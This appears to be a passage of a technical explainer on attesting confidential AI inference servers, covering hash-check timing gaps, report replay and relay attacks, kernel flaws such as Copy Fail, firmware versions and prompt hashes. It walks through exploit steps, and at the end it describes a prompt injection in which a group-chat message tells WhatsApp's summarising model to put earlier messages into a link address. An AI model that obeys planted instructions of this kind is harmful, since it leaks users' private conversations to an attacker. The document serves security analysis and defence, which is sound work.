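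For AI servers, the most important code that WarpGuard excludes is JIT-compiled code. WarpGuard needs a map of each GPU kernel before the program starts, but PyTorch can generate kernels while the program is running. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave this problem to future work. A server could analyse each kernel just after compiling it, but the map would then describe whatever the compiler had produced, so it could expose a later hijack but not a bad compilation.

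### The other WarpGuard

A month earlier, *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) described an unrelated system with the same name that blocks bad jumps instead of reporting them. It inserts a check before a risky jump in the native code and stops the GPU kernel if the destination isn't allowed. It can also handle JIT-compiled code, because it works out its rules when the code is loaded.

The system's protection is partial by design. Santos-Grueiro analysed 77 CUDA binaries with 51,621 places where control can move from one part of the code to another. Many of these jumps have a fixed destination and need no check. For others, the native code doesn't contain enough information to determine which destinations are legitimate, so the system labels the jumps unsupported instead of assuming they are safe. An operator can then refuse to run that code or accept the risk.

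The paper also reports an audit of 125 items of native code, which gives some idea of how often GPU kernels are open to this kind of hijacking. Of these, 86 had no jump that an attacker could redirect. Compilers often copy a short function into the code that calls it, which removes the return address. The doubling example would probably have no redirectable jump either.

Unlike Lindenmeier and colleagues' system, this one produces no evidence for a remote verifier. A user could still learn that a server uses it if the launch digest covers the software that inserts the checks. The same applies to tools that catch the original memory error before it can redirect anything. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 13% for such a tool on 44 programs, including language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

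## What can change between the check and the use?

A hash describes data as it was when the machine computed the hash, but people rely on it later. Security researchers call the interval a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap. Suppose an AI server hashes its weights file at 9:00 and loads it at 9:01, its processor signs an attestation report at 10:00, and a user's question arrives at 10:05. This sequence has three gaps, which need separate remedies. The file can change between 9:00 and 9:01, the loaded software can change between 9:01 and 10:00, and by 10:05 the report may no longer describe the machine that receives the question.

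### Between hashing a file and loading it

IMA, the part of Linux that hashes files before use, reads the whole file to compute the hash. To run the program, Linux then needs the file's contents again, and it normally takes them from the page cache, a copy of recently read files that it keeps in spare memory. If that copy is gone, Linux reads from the disk again, and IMA doesn't hash the data from that second read.

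Bohling and colleagues built a virtual disk that exploits this by returning the genuine data on the first read and altered data afterwards. They were considering an attacker who tampers with a disk's firmware at the factory or in transit. The host of a confidential VM can do this more easily because it supplies the virtual disk. The researchers only had to change one function in QEMU, which many hosts already use.

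Their test machine had 512 megabytes of memory, and they set IMA to refuse any program whose hash didn't match:

| Program under attack | How much of the targeted data changed |
|---|---|
| 1 MB, run immediately | None, because Linux used the cached copy |
| 768 MB, too large for memory | 201,202 of 201,216 memory pages |
| 64 MB, left waiting for two minutes while another program took 256 MB of memory | About 64% |
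| 1 MB, run a second time after the researchers had emptied the cache | All of it |

IMA allowed the program to run every time. A hash check on model weights could fail in the same way. A machine with 128 gigabytes of memory can't cache all of a 140-gigabyte file, so a server that hashes the file and then reopens it by name will read much of it from disk twice.

With dm-verity, the second read is as safe as the first, because Linux checks each block every time it reads one from the disk. A related tool, fs-verity, does this for individual files. Bohling and colleagues also recommend encryption that detects tampering, since a disk without the key can't produce altered data that passes the check.

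A program can also close the gap itself by using the exact bytes it hashed. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that does this. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model for some task. In their scenario, one company owns the adapter, another has confidential prompts, and neither trusts the cloud operator or wants to show its data to the other. The service's loader works like this:

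1. It reads each file of the public model into the confidential VM's memory, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers.
2. It hashes the copy in memory and compares the result with the approved hash.
3. It gives that same copy to OpenVINO, the software that runs the model, instead of giving it a file name to open.
4. It fetches the encrypted adapter. The adapter's owner checks the machine's attestation report and sends the key, and the loader decrypts the adapter in memory without ever writing it to a disk.

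If *b* is the block of bytes in memory, the loader enforces two conditions:

```
H(b) = approved hash
bytes that OpenVINO uses = b
```

An ordinary hash check enforces only the upper condition. The lower condition prevents the host from replacing the data after the check, because the host can't alter the VM's encrypted memory and the loader never rereads the disk. Li and colleagues also turned off swapping, which lets Linux move data from memory to a disk and read it back later. With swapping on, the host could have had access to the verified bytes again.

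Loading the right adapter doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. This service multiplied the adapter's contribution by a scale factor of 2. If a wrong setting made that factor 0, every hash would still match, but the answers would come from the public model alone. The loader therefore checks the scale factor along with the names and shapes of the adapter's parts. In a test on two prompts, the adapter changed the output at a scale of 2 and had no effect at 0.

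Li and colleagues also tested the service with packages that had a wrong identifier, hash, key or size, and it rejected all of them. Those packages were wrong before the check, so the tests don't cover a swap after it. The argument that a later swap isn't possible rests on the design, though the design is simple enough to be convincing.

The main drawback is memory use, since everything has to fit inside the VM. A model with 8 billion parameters used 29.3 of the machine's 32 gigabytes. The service ran entirely on the main processor, where that model produced about 2 tokens (pieces of words) per second, compared with 72 on an NVIDIA H20 GPU. A GPU version would also have to protect the bytes on their way to the GPU.

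### Between loading the software and signing the report

Software can also change after it has loaded correctly. In 2008, Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues demonstrated this in *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing*, using a small login program on a PC with a TPM. After the PC had measured and started the program, the researchers changed one byte of its code in memory. Changing it from 0x74 to 0x75 made the processor jump to another instruction when two values were different instead of when they were equal, so the program began to accept any wrong password.

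The TPM's registers still held the values for the genuine program, because nothing had extended them since. The researchers' tool then restored the original byte, so even a new hash of the program's memory would have matched the genuine program's.

The tool was a kernel module, which stood in for an attacker who had exploited a flaw in the kernel. It worked by editing page tables, the kernel's records of which physical memory each program uses and what the program may do with it. Bratus and colleagues changed a program's code in three ways:

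- They gave another program write access to the physical memory that held the victim's code. The victim's own page table stayed the same, so monitoring it would not have helped.
- They pointed the victim's page table at different physical memory, which held the attacker's code.
- They made the victim's code writable in its own page table and overwrote it.

The damage can go beyond a misleading report. A TPM can store a key and release it only while the registers hold certain values. The researchers cite a certificate authority's software that protects its signing key this way. If an attacker alters that software after the measurement, the TPM still releases the key.

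Bratus and colleagues proposed connecting the processor's memory protection to the TPM, so that any attempt to change measured code would change a TPM register. They couldn't modify a processor, so they imitated the hardware with Xen, a program that runs virtual machines and sits beneath their operating systems. When a program starts, the Linux kernel sends Xen the location of the program's code in memory. If Xen then detects a page-table change that would make this memory writable or replace it, the system extends a register of the virtual machine's emulated TPM with a random number, as the original IMA did. The virtual machine then fails its next attestation.

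They considered hashing the code again after every change but chose the random number because it was faster. A single change is enough to show tampering, so Xen can stop monitoring after the first one. They call the slowdown almost negligible, although programs start more slowly because Linux has to load all of a program's code at once.

On SEV-SNP, the launch digest cannot change after launch, so an alarm of this kind would have to use an emulated TPM. Software at the VM's highest privilege level could also prevent the change by making code pages read-only, as VMPL-KMI does for kernel modules. Neither approach stops an attack that leaves the code intact, such as malicious input that makes a program misuse its own functions.

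### Between the report and the user's reliance on it

WhatsApp Private Processing originally had a flaw that let an attacker reuse an old report. The reports contained no timestamp and no random value from the user's app, so the app couldn't distinguish a new report from a months-old one. Trail of Bits recorded the flaw as TOB-WAPI-7.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker would have had to break into one confidential VM once, perhaps through a side channel (a leak of secrets through timing or power use), and copy its attestation report and the private key for its connections. The attacker could then have run a fake server anywhere and presented the saved report to every user who connected. The report would have had a genuine signature and the expected launch digest, and it would have matched the stolen key. Stealing the keys of one encrypted connection normally exposes only that connection, but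 this theft would have let the attacker impersonate the service indefinitely.

Meta now puts a random value from the user's app in every report. A saved report contains the value from an earlier connection, so the app rejects it. TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, already makes the app send such a value at the start of each connection, so Meta didn't need an extra message. Trail of Bits recommends going further and using a value derived from all the messages that set up the connection.

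The value the verifier sends has to be unpredictable. Corgea's *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks* describes a mistake in Keylime, an open-source tool that checks machines through their TPMs. Keylime's verifier sent the same value each time, so an attacker with root access could collect valid signed reports before tampering with the machine and present them afterwards.

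The app also has to wait for the attestation result. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which lets the connection and the attestation start at the same time to avoid a delay. TLSLatch holds back the app's data until the attestation passes, and discards it if the attestation fails.

Even a fresh report can come from the wrong machine. In some protocols, the report replaces the certificate that normally identifies a server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the app then can't be sure whose server it has reached. *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, the IETF, describes how an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any machine in the world can divert a connection to that machine.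 In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe a relay attack that doesn't require an attestation key. The attacker forwards the app's random value to a genuine VM, passes the VM's report back to the app, and keeps the connection. If the report also contains a hash of the connection key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which might leak through a bug or be easy to guess because the VM had poor random numbers. This attack defeated all seven ways of tying a report to a connection. Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that it works because the VM produces its report while the connection is still being set up, before the key that will encrypt the user's data exists.

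Several vendors have accepted the finding. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) listed no patch at the time. Privasys now produces the report after the connection is ready, as the researchers recommend. Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast in July. Meta also acknowledged the results, according to Sardar, but in September the researchers still considered both Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. Van Lare, an executive at the security company Anjuna, agrees that the flaw is real but attributes it to the protocol, not the hardware. He recommends that machines pass attestation before they receive a secret for authenticating connections, as they do in Anjuna's own product. But an attacker who has stolen an attestation key could still pass that attestation. To rule out a diversion, the app or the operator has to know which machines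 are legitimate. Meta publishes the identities of its authorised hosts, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a way to prove which organisation a machine belongs to.

### A fresh report is not a fresh measurement

A random value proves that the processor signed the report after the app chose the value. It doesn't show when the processor took the measurement, and on SEV-SNP the processor computes the launch digest only once.

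Suppose a VM starts on Monday and an intruder takes control of it on Wednesday. On Thursday, an app sends a new random value and asks for a report. The report has a new signature and contains that value, but its launch digest is the same 48 bytes as on Monday. The digest would stay the same however often the app asked.

Runtime registers, such as those on TDX, can change after launch, but only when software extends them. An intruder can alter code already in memory, as Bratus and colleagues did, without extending the registers.

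A new measurement requires something to hash the memory again. Bratus and colleagues mention an older system, Copilot, in which a separate card in the computer regularly hashed the kernel's code. That doesn't work for a confidential VM, because a card outside the VM can't read its encrypted memory. The checking software has to run inside the VM, preferably at a higher privilege level than the kernel it checks.

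Even then, the checks can miss a short intrusion. Suppose the software checks the memory every 10 minutes, and an intruder alters the code for 1 minute and then restores it. If the intrusion starts at a random moment, the chance that a check falls within it is:

```
chance of detection = length of intrusion / time between checks = 1 / 10
```

An intruder who stays for one minute escapes detection 9 times out of 10. Copying a conversation might take only a second, which lowers the chance of detection to 1 in 600. But an intruder who breaks in seven times, for a minute each time, has about a 52% chance of being caught at least once, since 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

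These figures assume that the intruder doesn't know the schedule. An intruder who does can start just after a check and finish before the next one, every time. Checking at unpredictable moments prevents this, but if the checks still average one every 10 minutes, the chance of catching a one-minute intrusion remains about 1 in 10.

More frequent checks leave a machine less time for its real work. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, work out an example for a microcontroller, a tiny computer used in sensors and meters. The device needs 3.6 million processor cycles, or about half a second, to hash 4 kilobytes of program memory. If the fastest malware needs 1 million cycles to get in, do its work and erase itself, the device can never go longer than that without a check. It would then spend 3.6 million of every 4.6 million cycles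 checking itself, which leaves less than 22% for its real work.

### Recording when the code last changed

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues propose a solution, RATA, that can reveal an intrusion even if no check happens during it. A small circuit monitors the microcontroller's memory signals and records the time of every write to program memory. Software can't change this record, and any attempt to do so resets the device.

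The record is stored inside the memory region that the device hashes for attestation. The device computes its response with a secret key, so malware can't forge the recorded time. The verifier picks a starting time t₀ and accepts the response only if both of these conditions hold:

```
time of last change < t₀
response = keyed hash( verifier's random value, expected memory contents )
```

Suppose an electricity company installs a meter's software on Monday at 9:00 and sets t₀ to 9:01. On Wednesday at 3:00, malware replaces the software to report false readings, and at 3:01 it puts the original back. When the company checks the meter on Friday, the code is correct, but the recorded time of the last write is Wednesday at 3:01, later than t₀, because restoring the original also wrote to memory. The company would detect this one-minute intrusion every time, even if it checked only once a week.

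Many microcontrollers don't have a reliable clock, so a second version of RATA records the random value in the verifier's request instead of the time. After a change to the code, the device stores the value from the next genuine request and keeps it until the code changes again. The verifier has a record of when it sent each value. If the meter still returns Monday's value, nobody has changed the code since Monday's check. The device must check that each request comes from the verifier, or malware could send it an old value to store.

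Both versions add little hardware and don't slow the device's programs. They can also make attestation faster, because if the code hasn't changed since the last good check, the device can authenticate the record instead of hashing all its memory again. The researchers also used automated tools to prove that their circuits follow the rules the security proof depends on.

RATA suits devices with a few dozen kilobytes of program memory that rarely changes. A Linux server keeps loading programs and libraries, so a single record of the last change would be out of date within moments. A server version would need a record for each piece of code and a way to tell legitimate JIT compilation from an attack. RATA also doesn't monitor data, so it wouldn't detect a changed system prompt. Neither SEV-SNP nor TDX has a comparable record.

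### Why the order of measurements matters

The order in which a machine measures its own components affects how hard it is to cheat. Rowe's *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* gives the example of a company that scans each computer for viruses before letting it join the network. An infected computer can pass if the virus checker is corrupt, or if a corrupt kernel hides the infected files from it. The company therefore has other software measure the virus checker and the kernel.

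| Order | How an attacker can hide an infection |
|---|---|
| Measure the virus checker and the kernel, then scan | Corrupt one of them after its measurement and before the scan |
| Scan, then measure the virus checker | Corrupt the virus checker months earlier, and restore it just after the scan |
| Scan, then measure the kernel | Corrupt the kernel months earlier, and restore it just after the scan |

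With the order in the top row, an attacker can also corrupt the software that measures the virus checker or the kernel. The attacker can do this well in advance, but that software is normally better protected.

Rowe proves that this holds in general. Suppose that before a machine runs a check, it measures the components the check depends on. If a corrupt component still passes, and no other measurement shows a problem, the attacker must have either corrupted one of the check's dependencies after the machine measured it or corrupted something at a deeper level. Rowe calls this the "recent or deep" theorem.

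On an AI server, a monitor at the highest privilege level could measure the Linux kernel, which could then hash the inference server's code. If the kernel finishes two seconds after the monitor, an attacker trying to hide an altered inference server would have to take over the kernel within those two seconds or have compromised the monitor beforehand. The verifier can keep this window short by sending a random value at the start and rejecting late results.

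The theorem assumes that an uncorrupted component always measures correctly, but an uncorrupted virus checker can miss a new virus. The verifier also has to know the real order of the measurements, and Rowe notes that some ways of using a TPM let an attacker fake that order. The theorem applies only to components that are corrupt when the machine measures them, so an intruder who restores the inference server's code at 9:59 passes every check at 10:00.

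## What does a matching hash mean when the measured software has bugs?

A matching hash shows that a server started the expected software, bugs included. An attacker who exploits one of those bugs usually doesn't have to replace anything that the hash covers, so the measurement stays correct during and after the break-in. AMD does not claim that SEV-SNP prevents this. According to Asad and colleagues, a buffer overflow in a confidential VM's kernel is as exploitable as on any other Linux machine.

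### How a picture can take over a server

Suppose the chat app lets users attach greyscale pictures. The server reserves one byte of memory per pixel and then copies the picture in. Its programmer stored the size as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535 and starts again from 0 after that. (Real programs mostly use larger numbers, but those can wrap around too.) An attack could go like this:

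1. The attacker sends a picture of 300 by 300 pixels, which is 90,000 bytes. The stored size wraps around to 90,000 − 65,536 = 24,464.
2. The server reserves 24,464 bytes and copies in all 90,000. The other 65,536 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory.
3. That memory contains the address of the function that the server calls when it has finished with a picture. The attacker's bytes replace it with the address of another function in the same server, which runs shell commands.
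4. The server finishes with the picture and calls that function. The command it runs, also hidden in the picture, sends new conversations to the attacker.

Every instruction that ran came from the measured disk. The attacker could also have left the function address alone and changed only data, for example by switching on a logging option the builder had included for testing.

| Check | Result after the attack |
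|---|---|
| Launch digest | Unchanged, because the processor computed it before the picture arrived |
| dm-verity | Passes, because the disk is unchanged |
| IMA log | At most a new entry for the shell, which is an approved program |
| PS-UIE | Passes, because no unapproved code became executable |
| New report with the app's random value | Genuine, with the same launch digest as before |

An attacker who compromises a server can even misuse attestation. Asad and colleagues note that an attacker who gets in before the VM requests a report can have their own key included in the report. Hess and colleagues warn that in designs like Meta's, where the server runs in a container, an attacker who breaks out of the container could produce reports with false container measurements. They recommend blocking outgoing connections from containers, which would at least have made step 4 harder.

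Inference servers do have bugs like this. In November 2025, vLLM's developers disclosed CVE-2025-62164. vLLM can accept a prompt as a saved block of numbers instead of text, and a malformed block could make it write outside the memory it had reserved. Three months earlier, the security company Wiz had described a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server (unrelated to the Triton language) that let a remote attacker run code without logging in. An error message revealed the name of a private memory area, and the server let the attacker use that name to read and write there.

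### How much code has to be right

A flaw anywhere in the trusted computing base can undermine the user's privacy. The Linux source code passed 40 million lines in early 2025. A server compiles only part of that, because much of it supports hardware the server doesn't have, but even a tenth would be 4 million lines. A GPU's compiler tools and driver can double that, judging by those in the Honeycomb tests. Python, PyTorch and the inference server add more.

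Linux developers have assigned several thousand vulnerability identifiers a year since 2024, but they assign one to almost any fix that might affect security, so the total doesn't show how many flaws are serious.

Audits cover only part of this code. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on WhatsApp Private Processing but did not review AMD's or NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, or fully analyse the open-source software that ran the language models. A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on a review that left out third-party dependencies. In *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025), Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues report 21 findings from that review. One, which Meta fixed, was that the VM set up unnecessary network interfaces if the host offered them, and an attacker could have used these to send out stolen data.

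Some of the flaws in the measured image were already public. Hess and colleagues found outdated versions of two encryption libraries, Mbed TLS and OpenSSL, with weaknesses that could leak information through timing. They found no way to exploit these weaknesses against Private Processing. Meta updated Mbed TLS but kept its version of OpenSSL, partly because the newest one was much slower. A user's app would have accepted the image's launch digest either way.

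### Files that change in memory but not on disk

The picture attack leaves code unchanged, but some kernel flaws let an attacker alter a program in memory while its copy on disk still passes every check. In *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability*, Kellermann describes how he found such a flaw in Linux in 2022 while investigating damaged log files. A program with permission only to read the files was writing to them.

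The bug involved the page cache, where Linux keeps recently read files in memory. When a program sends a file through a pipe (a channel between programs), Linux can pass a reference to the cached page instead of copying it. A flag determines whether later writes to the pipe can go into the same page. Linux failed to reset this flag, so a program could write its own data into the cached copy of a file it was only allowed to read.

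The kernel didn't register the change, so it never wrote the altered page back to the disk. The change disappeared when the machine restarted or Linux needed the memory for something else. Kellermann found that the attack worked even on read-only disks, including CD-ROMs. Protecting the disk with dm-verity would not have helped, because the attack changes a block after dm-verity has checked it.

In April 2026, researchers at the security company Theori published a similar flaw, Copy Fail, which had been exploitable since 2017. Anyone who can run a program on the machine can use it to overwrite the cached copy of any file they can read, four bytes at a time (Im, 2026). The researchers altered the cached copy of `su`, a standard program that runs with root's rights no matter who starts it. Their 732-byte Python script gave them root on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE.

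CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warns that the change bypasses checksums and file-integrity checks. Im makes the narrower claim that tools that compare checksums of files on disk will miss it. A program that opens the file in the usual way gets the altered copy from the cache, so a new hash of that copy would expose the change. IMA could therefore detect the attack if it hashed the file for the first time after the change. If it had already hashed the file, it would probably not hash it again, because the kernel has no record of a change.

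To use Copy Fail, an attacker must already be running code on the machine, which an attack like the one with the picture could make possible. The picture gives the attacker control of a server that runs under an account with few rights, and the attacker can then use Copy Fail to get root access. With root access, the attacker may be able to take over the kernel, and IMA and PS-UIE both depend on an uncompromised kernel.

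A locked-down system reduces the risk without removing it. Talos Linux has a read-only root disk and no shell, but GitLab's *GHSA-m38g-vww2-mvgx* (2026) describes how an attacker who can start a container on a Talos machine could use Copy Fail to take over the whole machine. In *Exploit Fail*, Sidero Labs, which makes Talos, replied that its system has no Python to run the published script and that its default settings limit the damage. But an attacker's container can include its own copy of Python. Sidero Labs also told its customers to upgrade.

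### What AI has done to the pace

An AI tool called Xint Code found Copy Fail in about an hour, not counting earlier research by Taeyang Lee of Theori. InfoQ (2026) emphasises that the tool needed only one prompt from a person, but that prompt included Lee's key observation that unprivileged programs could pass cached pages of read-only files to the kernel's encryption code. The same scan found another flaw that could give an attacker root.

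More flaws of this kind soon followed. Rice (2026), in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, counts at least five in about a month: Copy Fail, two that share the name Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and PinTheft. AI helped find many of them. The best-known earlier examples, Dirty COW and Dirty Pipe, date from 2016 and 2022. Copy Fail showed everyone where to look, so the faster pace doesn't mean that AI has sped up the discovery of all kernel flaws by the same factor. PinTheft affects few machines because Arch is the only common version of Linux that includes the vulnerable module by default.

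According to Rice, the time between a public fix in the kernel's source code and a working exploit has fallen from weeks to hours. Dirty Frag's fix and exploit both came out on May 7, five days before the planned announcement. The exploit for Copy Fail took longer. Linux developers added the fix on April 1, and Theori published the flaw on April 29. Two days later, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was in circulation.

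This pace is awkward for an attested service. An administrator can sometimes patch an ordinary server's kernel while it runs. If an attested server allowed that, its launch digest would still identify the old kernel, so a user couldn't see that the operator had fixed the flaw. The operator therefore has to build a new image, publish its digest, restart the machines and withdraw the old digest. Approving a fix quickly also has risks. The fix for Dirty Frag made an older flaw, Fragnesia, exploitable, and a researcher published it on May 13. An operator who had rushed to approve the repaired kernel would have needed to replace it within a week.

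### When a good hash should stop being good

When someone finds a flaw in the measured software, its hash still matches the reference value, so an app will keep accepting the software until the app is updated to reject it.

Both audits of Private Processing found that nothing made the app stop accepting old images. Proofs from the public log had no expiry date, so an attacker could have used an old image with known flaws indefinitely. In Hess and colleagues' scenario, researchers publish a flaw and Meta releases a repaired image. A dishonest engineer then starts the old image on a server and redirects users to it. The app accepts the old image because Meta once published it.

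The three-week limit that Meta then set for VM images still lets apps accept an image with a known flaw. If Cloudflare signs a proof on May 1 and someone publishes a flaw on May 2, apps can keep accepting the vulnerable image until May 22 unless Meta revokes it sooner. Trail of Bits suggested 24 hours as a long-term goal. The proof would then expire on May 2, but every server would need a new proof every day, and a long outage at the log could stop the whole service.

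An app can instead demand a minimum security version number. The builder raises this number only when a release fixes a security flaw:

| Image | Change | Security version |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | New feature | 6 |
| 41 | Faster start-up | 6 |
| 42 | Fix for a kernel flaw | 7 |
| 43 | New feature | 7 |

An app that requires version 7 accepts images 42 and 43 and rejects the others. In SEV-SNP, a software owner can include this version number in a statement signed before launch, and the attestation report repeats the number. An app that trusts the owner's key can therefore reject the owner's older releases without keeping a list of digests. For Meta's design, Hess and colleagues suggested putting the number in the measured ramdisk and having the VM refuse any container whose number is lower than the VM's.

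The builder chooses the number, so a dishonest builder could assign a 7 to any image. The minimum also has to reach the app. If it is part of the app's code, the app keeps accepting old images when the user doesn't install updates.

### Minimum versions for the firmware

The firmware that produces the attestation report can have flaws too. AMD's version number combines four parts: the Secure Processor's boot loader, its operating system, the SEV-SNP firmware and the main processor's microcode. Newer chips add a fifth. An attestation report contains four of these combined numbers:

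| Version in the report | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Launch | The firmware when the VM started |
| Current | The firmware running now |
| Reported | The version whose key signed the report |
| Committed | The oldest version the machine can return to |

The reported version can lag behind the current one, because AMD needs time to issue certificates after an update. A verifier has to check each component's reported version against a minimum, since new microcode doesn't make up for old SEV-SNP firmware. The committed version limits rollback but doesn't prevent it. If the SEV-SNP firmware is at 25 and the committed version is 22, the host can roll back to 23, which may have a known flaw.

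A firmware version also doesn't show whether a protection is switched on. Version 5 of the report format therefore adds two mitigation fields, one for the protections that were active when the VM started and one for those active now. Suppose a VM starts on Monday and the host activates a protection on Wednesday. A report from Thursday lists that protection only in the second field. A cautious verifier would reject this VM, because an attacker could have exploited the unprotected flaw on Tuesday. These fields cover the platform, so they don't show whether anyone has patched vLLM.

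A minimum version can only reflect flaws the verifier knows about. In August 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD about FABRICKED, the attack that forges reports by misrouting memory writes. AMD published its advisory in April 2026. During those eight months, there was no public reason for a user's app to require the repaired firmware. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack could also switch on debug mode after a VM had passed attestation, letting the host read the VM's memory.

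Old flaws can also become more dangerous. AMD disclosed the flaw behind BadFuse in 2021, with few technical details. Shen and Qin searched AMD's old security bulletins for a flaw they could exploit, reconstructed this one by analysing the firmware, and published a working attack in 2026.

### Firmware that vouches for itself

WhatsApp's app required a minimum firmware version, but it relied on the version number that the firmware itself reported. Hess and colleagues recorded this as TOB-WAPI-8, a high-severity finding.

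An app can get the version from two places. One is the attestation report, which the firmware fills in. The other is AMD's certificate for the signing key, which states the firmware version that the key belongs to. Firmware can derive the keys for older versions than its own but not for newer ones. The app read only the report, which allowed this attack:

1. An engineer at Meta gets an AMD processor with an old boot loader and uses a flaw published in 2021 to load malicious firmware.
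2. The malicious firmware writes a report with the launch digest of a genuine Private Processing image, the hash of a key that the engineer controls, and the newest version numbers.
3. It signs the report with the key for the old version, the only kind it has.
4. The engineer's fake server sends the app this report and AMD's genuine certificate for the old version.
5. The app finds a valid signature, the right digest and a high enough version, and sends the user's messages.

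The certificate in step 4 contained the true version, but the app never compared it with the version in the report. Meta added that comparison, and Trail of Bits says the app now enforces minimum versions set in its own source code. The forged report would now fail because the engineer can't sign with a newer version's key. The fix, like any minimum version, doesn't help on chips vulnerable to BadFuse.

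### What the user would know without a hash

Attestation is still useful when the measured software has bugs, because an ordinary server has bugs too and its users have even less information. Asad and colleagues point out that without attestation, an operator could run the software unencrypted or run a different program, and the user couldn't tell. An operator could also claim in May 2026 that it had fixed Copy Fail when it had done nothing. If an app accepts only digests of images with the repaired kernel, that operator can't get users' questions while running the old one, as long as the hardware and firmware aren't compromised.

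This works only if someone can find out which kernel a digest corresponds to. Meta records the versions and hashes of its open-source components, but outsiders couldn't fully rebuild its images at the time of the audit, so they had to rely partly on Meta's word. Publishing images also helps attackers, who can study a copy and test an exploit before using it on the real service. Trail of Bits still recommended publishing them, along with tools for running them on public clouds, because independent researchers need the same access to find flaws before attackers do.

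A public log is also useful after a flaw becomes public. If an app had saved the digests it accepted in April, its user could use the log in May to check whether any of those images contained the vulnerable kernel. The user could not tell from the digests whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

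## What does a hash of the weights say about how the model will behave?

Even a server with no bugs runs a model whose behaviour nobody can read off its code. A matching hash shows that the server loaded the approved weights. What the model then writes also depends on everything else that goes into the calculation:

```
output = f( weights, adapter, prompt, settings, random seed )
```

The prompt is all the text the model reads. It includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any documents or tool results the server adds, and the user's latest message.

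### Which inputs a service can pin

An adapter can change a model's abilities while the hash of the base weights stays the same. Li and colleagues tested an adapted model with 8 billion parameters on tracking what customers wanted in conversations about hotels and restaurants. They report that it got 65.75% of answers exactly right, a gain of 48.75 percentage points.

Sampling settings control how the server picks each word from the model's scores. Suppose the next word can be "safe", with a score of 2, or "unsafe", with a score of 1. The server divides each score by a setting called the temperature and converts the results into probabilities. It picks "unsafe" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, and less than 1% of the time at 0.2. The random seed determines which users get the rarer word.

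Hardware also affects a model's answers slightly. Li and colleagues ran the same model and adapter on 400 prompts, always taking the highest-scoring word. An Intel processor and an NVIDIA H20 GPU gave identical answers to 396 of them. The other four differed because two words had almost equal scores and rounding changed which one scored higher.

| Input | Can an attested service pin it? |
|---|---|
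| Weights and adapter | Yes, if measured code checks their hashes and loads those same bytes |
| System prompt | Yes, in a file on the measured disk or through a hash of its own |
| Sampling settings | Yes, if the server ignores values from outside |
| Random seed | Possible, but everyone who asked the same question would get the same answer |
| Type of processor or GPU | Yes, through the hardware's own reports |
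| Conversation so far | The user's app can send it with every request, as WhatsApp's does |
| Documents and tool results | Only if they come from a fixed collection |
| The user's message | No, but the user knows what it contains |

### Two system prompts, one set of weights

Some features of WhatsApp Private Processing let the model search the web. According to Meta's white paper, a model inside the confidential VM writes the search query, which leaves the VM as plain text. Meta passes it to a search engine without the user's identity. The user can see the exact query and can turn searching off. Meta says it designed the model and its prompts to put as little of the conversation as possible into the query. The user's privacy therefore depends partly on how a prompt is worded.

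Suppose two services use this design with the same weights, and a user writes that she is Ana Ruiz, that her ferritin (a measure of stored iron) is 8, and that she wants to know about new treatments:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Same | Same |
| System prompt | Search in general terms and leave out personal details | Include the user's details in every search so that the results fit |
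| Likely query | new treatments for iron deficiency | Ana Ruiz ferritin 8 new iron deficiency treatment |
| What leaves the VM | A medical topic | A name and a test result |

Both queries fit within Meta's limit of 100 characters. An app that checked the server's code and the weights but not the prompt would accept both services, although one keeps the user's medical details inside the VM and the other sends them out.

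### What a published prompt hash tells the user

Meta does pin its prompts by putting their hashes in the public log, in a separate category from the weights. Other categories cover smaller inputs, such as a list of trending topics and the thresholds for content checks. A user's app can therefore detect that Meta has changed a prompt even if nothing else has changed.

As with the weights, though, only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement can read the prompt. Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed the prompts in 2025 and found three: one for summarising long conversations, one for short conversations, and one for checking the summaries against Meta's standards. They judged all three fit for purpose. Meta used both summarising prompts with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model. Anyone could download and study that model without learning how Meta instructed it.

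Reviewers' judgment applies only to the prompts they read. If the prompts change, the user sees a new hash, and someone has to review the text again. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended a precise framework for such repeat reviews. They also suggested depositing the prompts and weights with a third party, so that in a dispute it would be possible to prove what the machine had run.

The hash doesn't even show which prompt the server uses for which job, because of the file-renaming flaw that Meta left unfixed. In an example from Hess and colleagues, the server uses the short-conversation prompt for long conversations.

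### Instructions hidden in the data

The server joins the system prompt and the user's messages into one block of text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as data. Bakos Lang and colleagues consider this weakness inherent to language models, and they regard guardrails and extra training as useful precautions but not hard security boundaries.

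They found a way to use it against WhatsApp's summaries:

1. An attacker joins a group chat late and can't see the earlier messages.
2. The attacker posts a message with instructions for the summarising model: add a link to the attacker's website and put the earlier messages in its address.
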